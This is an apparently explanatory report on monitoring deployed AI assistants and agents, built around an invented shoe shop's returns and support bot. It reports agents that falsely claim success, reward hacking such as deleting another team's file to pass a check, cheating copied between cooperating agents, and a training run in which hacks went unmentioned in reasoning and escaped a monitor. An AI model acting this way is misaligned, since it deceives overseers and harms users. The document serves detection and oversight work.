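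| Metric | Possible fault | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Loops, or stopping too early | Harder requests |
| Tool mix | Skipped policy checks | A new tool |
| Repeated calls (same tool, same inputs) | An agent that is stuck | Waiting for a slow system |
| Cost | Loops, or a cache that no longer works | Longer conversations |
| Records or files changed | Changes outside the task | Larger tasks |

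As with other slices, the shop should compare returns only with earlier returns. It should also be careful with alerts on single steps, because an alert with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step will flag about 18% of normal 20-step runs.

Repetition looks like a promising metric. *From Sequence to Structure* used its own risk score to pick the most anomalous step in each failed run, and those steps had an average repetition score of 0.981 and an average stagnation score of 0.883. Because the steps were picked this way, the figures don't establish how well repetition would distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

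The order of the tool calls can also expose a false claim of success. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, Advani found that agents often read data, changed nothing and then claimed to have finished. A simple classifier that used only the sequence of calls reached an AUROC of 0.95 on new tasks. All of those runs had failed, so the classifier learned to distinguish false claims from admitted failures. A monitor has to distinguish false claims from real successes, and that comparison is harder to arrange. On tau2-bench, which did include real successes, a classifier that used the words of the conversation reached 0.83.

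Model judges did much worse. Advani tested five of them with five kinds of prompt, and none exceeded 0.65 on tau2-bench, even with the full task specification. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better. The shop doesn't need a judge for the simplest cases, because a short rule can flag every run that reports a refund without having made a refund call.

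### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Some false reports of success come from reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task but violates the task's purpose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often this happens in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate among the 20 models was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The margins of error are wide, so small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a rate of 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

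Faisal describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, yet the run would have passed a check that measured only free space.

Gray Swan wrote the scenarios itself, so its rates don't predict how often an agent would cheat on the shop's returns. They do show that one model's completion report can deserve far less trust than another's. The shop could measure the rate on its own tasks with the method of *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), which places shortcuts in test tasks so that software can detect their use without human or model judges. In a test copy of its system, the shop might add a function that closes a return request without issuing the refund, forbid the agent to use it, and count how often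 the agent uses it anyway.

### When cheating spreads to the baseline

Agents that work together often read one another's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when that output includes a cheat. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but agents could report that it was faulty.

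Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Having an AI reviewer reject cheats helped only partly. It rejected 171 of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

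The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often a first cheat would arise in a working system.

Even so, the result is a reason not to use an agent's peers as its baseline. Suppose the shop runs 50 agents with shared notes, and an alert compares each agent's share of unusually quick returns with the median of the others. If one agent finds a way to close requests without checking the parcel, it stands out. Once 45 agents have copied it, the median has moved, and the five that still follow the procedure look abnormal. A chart of closed requests would show an improvement. The shop should keep a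 baseline from agents that worked without the shared notes. Repeated runs meant to test agreement should also start without them, since otherwise the runs may agree only because of copying.

### Control charts for several agents

A chart can also track a group of agents. Helm and colleagues regularly asked every agent in a simulated group the same questions and converted the answers to embeddings. Their software used the distances between agents and between points in time to compute one number for the state of the group. It raised an alarm when that number was too many standard deviations from its average over a reference period.

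In the main simulation, five agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, and the right answers to ten of them changed over time. A chart with a fixed reference period kept raising alarms as the agents learned the new answers. A chart that used the most recent 200 steps mostly avoided these alarms.

The researchers then had one agent give a meaningless fixed reply more and more often, up to 75% of the time. When this change took ten steps, the rolling chart raised several alarms. When it took 800 steps, the chart stayed mostly within its limits while the other agents slowly became less accurate. The rolling chart adjusted to the slow change, just as the shop's rolling baseline would adjust to a slow decline. Helm and colleagues show that a cumulative-sum chart with a rolling reference has the same weakness.

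The method would need changes before a shop could use it. It computes each point using data from the whole period, including what came later, and an alarm doesn't identify the agent responsible. The simulated agents were also much simpler than ones that process returns.

### Checking the final state

The best available evidence that an agent has done its task is the state of the system afterwards, read by software that doesn't rely on the agent's report. After each return, the shop can query its database to confirm that:

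- a refund exists for an item in the request
- the amount equals the price paid
- the shipping label belongs to the same order
- no unrelated record has changed

The last check requires a comparison with the records from before the run. These queries need little computation, so the shop can run them after every return. It should repeat a failed check a few minutes later, in case the payment system was slow to update. For a programming agent, the equivalent is to run tests and list the changed files. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, because the cheating agents had passed every visible test.

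It also helps to decide in advance what evidence each of the agent's claims requires. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 100 tasks in which a necessary tool has failed, so that software can compare the agent's report with the evidence it had. For the shop, "I have refunded your boots" might require a payment reference that exists in the payment system.

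An agent can make some of these checks itself before it reports success. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested this on agents producing three-dimensional parts in computer-aided design. Agents that made a single attempt claimed to have finished 153 of 156 parts, but only 64.1% of those claims were right. When agents had to measure the part first, they claimed completion in 80.8% of attempts, and 96.0% of those claims were right. The number of parts that looked valid but failed at least one requirement fell from 22 to five. Because some of these failures remained, an independent check is still worth keeping.

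An agent can reach the correct final state without following the rules. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues (2026) on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark, in which 27% to 78% of the recorded successes involved a procedural violation, such as skipping a required policy check. If the shop's agent refunds the right boots without confirming who the customer is, the database will still look correct. The monitor therefore also has to check the trace for required steps.

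Some tasks have no complete check of the final state. If the customer wrote only "the boots", the database can show which pair the agent refunded but not which she meant. The shop can send her a confirmation that takes the item and amount from the database, not from the agent's summary, and ask her to reply if it is wrong. This resembles the telecom tasks in which false success was rare, although Advani cautions that one such setting can't establish the cause.

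Other results, such as whether a courier collected the parcel, lie outside the shop's systems or arrive too late. If the shop asks an agent to summarise a year of complaints, it has no correct summary to compare the agent's with. Software can confirm that every quoted complaint exists and that the totals add up, but a person has to read a sample to judge whether the summary leaves out something important.

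## Errors that stay confident, consistent and within the baseline

None of the signals described so far reliably detects the outdated delivery charge on the invented shop's help page. The model copies the charge with a probability close to 1, gives the same figure however the customer words the question, and has done so since launch. Confidence, consistency and deviation from a baseline are all measured from the application's own output, so an error that never varies looks the same as a correct answer.

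Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) prove in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that when two models judge pairs of opposite statements, no statistic computed from their verdicts alone can separate shared knowledge from shared error. Suppose both models accept "These boots are waterproof" and reject "These boots are not waterproof". Their verdicts would be identical whether or not the boots were waterproof, so someone has to check the boots to know whether the models are right.

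### Four causes

Models learn some false claims in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that training text inevitably contains errors and half-truths, and argues that the training objective would produce errors even if the text had none. If hundreds of online reviews call the shop's best-selling boots waterproof, the assistant may repeat the claim although the boots only resist light rain. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that models can also be wrong with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge.

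One outdated or wrong source document can cause many errors. If 400 of the day's 20,000 questions are about the delivery charge, the old help page accounts for half of the 800 wrong answers.

The model can also misread an instruction in the system prompt. Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "Outlet shoes are excluded from free returns", which means customers pay the postage. If the model takes it to mean that customers can't return outlet shoes at all, it will give everyone who asks the same wrong answer. Rewording the customer's question won't reveal the error, because the system prompt stays the same. The shop would have to reword the instruction and see whether the answers change.

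Finally, training can reward guessing over admitting doubt. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so a model trained on such scores learns to guess. If the test deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would earn an average of 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 points, and a guess less likely to be right would lose points on average.

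### How common these errors are

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested whether models still answer wrongly when a question is reworded. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, answered factual questions without access to documents. The researchers then tried about ten rewordings of each question, with several instructions and sampling settings. For 62% of the wrong answers, the model answered at least one version correctly. For 36%, it answered every version wrongly with no sign of doubt.

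That 36% fell to 4% when the researchers told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Most of the persistent errors were therefore guesses that the model withdrew in at least one version of the prompt. The shop could add a similar instruction to its own prompt, but it should check how many correct answers turn into "I don't know".

The remaining 4% were harder to detect. Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed half of them on average, though this varied widely between methods. The wrong answers in this group could differ from one another, so a consistency check would still catch some. Kim and colleagues call errors that persist through every rewording "confabulations", whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for arbitrary errors, which tend to vary.

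*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether the answers a model repeats are correct. Participants in a graduate course collected 50 answers to each question from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A check that required 80% agreement would have passed about seven in ten of its wrong answers. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those. In a smaller test with ten answers per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached it in 88% of cases and was also wrong in 36% of those.

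These rates are much higher than one should expect from a support assistant, since GPT-4.1 got only about half of the questions right. Multiple choice also inflates agreement. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 chose the same answer text on only 56% of questions, so part of its apparent certainty came from a preference for certain positions. A few of the official answers may also be wrong.

Models can also be certain and wrong about things they know. *HACK* (2025) examined errors that models made despite knowing the correct answer. The models made between 9% and 43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

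Because the range is so wide, the shop should measure the share on its own traffic. The 1,000 random answers it labelled to set thresholds include about 40 wrong ones. Sending each of those 40 questions ten more times, plus five rewordings of each, takes 600 calls. If 16 of the questions always get the same wrong answer, consistency checks can't detect about 40% of the shop's errors, give or take about 15 percentage points.

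### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

An operator can ask a second model the same question and compare the answers. How much this helps depends on how often both models are wrong together. If they are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose the shop's assistant and the second model are each wrong 4% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.16% of questions, or 32 a day. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 when models judged false claims. With that correlation, both would be wrong on 1.12% of questions, or 224 a day. Comparing their answers would miss the errors where both gave the same wrong answer.

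Wrong answers are often consistent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both got wrong. Chance would have produced about five matches, given how often each model picked each wrong option.

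Choosing a model from another family makes little difference. Gorbett and colleagues tested this using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its activations. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but pairs from different families still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs within a family. With another type, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse. The difference is small because much of the overlap comes from the formula's p₁p₂ term, which depends only on how accurate the models are.

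Better models don't solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. It also found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

Adding more models brings diminishing returns. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

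k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. For the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), with nine model judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

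In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on competition mathematics, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). No method that selects one of their answers can be right on those problems. With so few cases, the true share could be from 3% to 8%.

A second model is still useful when it disagrees with the first. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the less accurate classifier of a pair disagreed with about 40% of the better one's errors. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, although the answers didn't show which model was right. The shop can therefore have a person review cases where the models disagree, but it shouldn't treat agreement as proof that an answer is correct.

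If two models both accept a claim and its opposite, they must share a mistake, so testing opposite statements can expose some shared errors without labels. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false, but such contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% of the accepted claims false.

Operators of open models can also train a classifier on activations to look for errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues used one to rank claims that both models had accepted. Of the 10% ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.82 on familiar datasets to about 0.65 on new ones, so the shop would need labelled examples from its own traffic.

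### When the signal becomes the target

A signal can also stop detecting errors because someone has trained or tuned the system to improve that signal. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

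A chart of hacking-related words would have shown a large improvement during this run. But a monitor that relied on the model mentioning its hacks would have missed about one in nine of them at the start and more than one in three by the end.

A model can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Flouro and Chadwick compressed a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which raised the agreement between its answers to reworded questions from 23.8% to 55.9%. When they asked the original model for the largest planet in ten different ways, its answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn. The compressed model answered "the sun" six times out of ten. This is one example from a very small model, and compression made the answers less consistent on a separate set of factual questions. Flouro and Chadwick advise against optimising consistency without also measuring accuracy.

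The shop could make the same mistake while editing its prompt. Suppose it tries 20 equally good versions and has a judge score 1,000 answers from each. With the random error of 0.63 points from the earlier example, the highest-scoring version will look about 1.2 points better than average by luck alone. Scoring a fresh sample would remove that lucky lead, but it would not help if the winning prompt had only made the assistant sound more certain and the judge gave higher scores to answers that sounded certain.

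The lesson applies only to changes that can raise a score without correcting the answers. If low confidence leads an engineer to find and rewrite a confusing help page, the score and the answers can both improve. The shop should keep at least one measure, such as a random audit, out of all training and prompt selection.

### Evidence from outside the model

Comparing each reply with its source documents is one way to bring in outside evidence. Software splits the reply into claims, and a model judges whether the documents saved in the trace support each one. This can expose an invented bereavement fare or return period, because no document contains it. But a faithful summary of a wrong document still passes. So does a correct quotation of the 30-day policy to a customer who bought outlet shoes, unless the check also uses her order.

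The checking model can also be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, about half of the mistakes that all nine judges shared were false reports of a contradiction. A second judge asked to confirm an alarm may therefore just repeat the first judge's mistake.

Giving the model more information doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In tests by Kim and colleagues, methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the errors that had remained after every rewording. The researchers suggest that success depends on whether the added text contains the missing fact.

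To find a wrong document, the shop has to compare it with a more authoritative source. A nightly script could compare every delivery charge on the help pages with the charge at checkout. This works for prices, dates and stock levels, but not for a paragraph on how to care for leather.

Sending questions with known answers through the whole application can reveal all four causes, including a misread system prompt. These questions cover only subjects that somebody thought to test, and the expected answers need an independent source. If an employee copied the expected delivery charge from the outdated page, the assistant will pass the test every day with the wrong charge.

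Expert audits can find errors that nobody anticipated, provided that the experts read random answers. If they read only flagged answers, they will rarely see a confident, consistent error. The chance of finding a fault that affects a share q of answers at least once among n random ones is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The outdated page affects 2% of answers, so a random sample of 50 answers has a 64% chance of including at least one of its errors, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. For a fault that affects only 20 answers a day, or 0.1%, a 95% chance would require a sample of about 3,000. If such a fault could cost the shop a lot of money, as in conversations about refunds, the shop should draw a separate random sample from those conversations.

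The audit should include some answers that no signal flagged, to find examples of errors the monitoring misses. In the earlier example, where the signal catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of right answers, 500 unflagged answers would contain about five errors. If the auditor finds that one of them came from a help page, she can search the traces for that page's identifier and find every other customer who received the same information.

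Auditors also make mistakes. An employee who remembers the old delivery charge may approve an answer that quotes it without checking, and a misconception that is common in training text is probably common among people. Some evidence suggests that people's errors overlap less than models' do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But forecasting differs from checking a shop's policy, and colleagues with the same training may make more similar errors than independent forecasters do.

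Outcomes don't depend on what the model or the auditor believes. The shop can record each delivery charge the assistant quotes and compare it with what the customer pays. But this comparison misses customers who leave without buying because the quoted charge is too high.

### Which signals catch which failures

The table covers eight failures, and the first four have occurred at a steady rate since launch. "Caught" means the signal usually exposes the failure, "sometimes" means it depends on the circumstances, and "missed" means the signal cannot reliably expose it. "Confidence" covers both token probabilities and stated confidence. Known-answer questions and random audits have no column because they can catch any of these failures if a question covers it or the sample includes it.

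Fabricated details often vary when a model answers the same question several times, but current models sometimes repeat them. A learned false belief tends to persist when the question is reworded. Wu and colleagues found stable wrong answers of this kind to statistics questions. An outdated page leads to conflicting answers only if some customers receive the new information from another page. Checking answers against source documents can expose a false belief or a misread instruction only if a document states the correct fact.

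Ten identical refusals pass a consistency check, but the shop can notice that another customer received an answer to the same question. A new safety filter may raise the refusal rate or change the replies to test prompts. A refusal can't be checked against a document because it contains no claim.

When part of a conversation is lost, the model's confidence reflects only the text that remains. Replaying the shortened prompt reproduces the error, but replaying the full conversation may not. Pandey and Singh noticed such a fault through a drop in another metric. Short test prompts would not reveal it because they have no history to lose. Checking the reply against source documents helps only if the reply also contradicts one of them.

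A model's confidence in a single answer doesn't show that the model has changed. Answers from before and after the change may conflict, live metrics may shift, and checking answers against sources can expose some of the new errors. Fixed test prompts are designed to detect model changes and catch most of them.

For agents, confidence at the last step worked well for detecting errors in web searches, but stated confidence was close to guessing on airline tasks. Errors can also show up as different final states across repeated runs, or as an abnormal order of tool calls. If an agent has falsely reported refunds since launch, test prompts miss the problem because the baseline already includes it, but a query to the shop's database can show that no refund exists.

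| Failure | Confidence | Consistency | Deviation from baseline | Fixed test prompts | Comparison with documents or records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated detail | Sometimes | Sometimes | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| False belief from training | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes |
| Outdated help page | Missed | Sometimes | Missed | Missed | Missed by a check against the page itself |
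| Misread system prompt | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes |
| Unjustified refusal | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Missed |
| Lost conversation history | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes | Missed | Sometimes |
| Changed model | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes | Caught | Sometimes |
| Agent's false report of success | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Missed | Caught |
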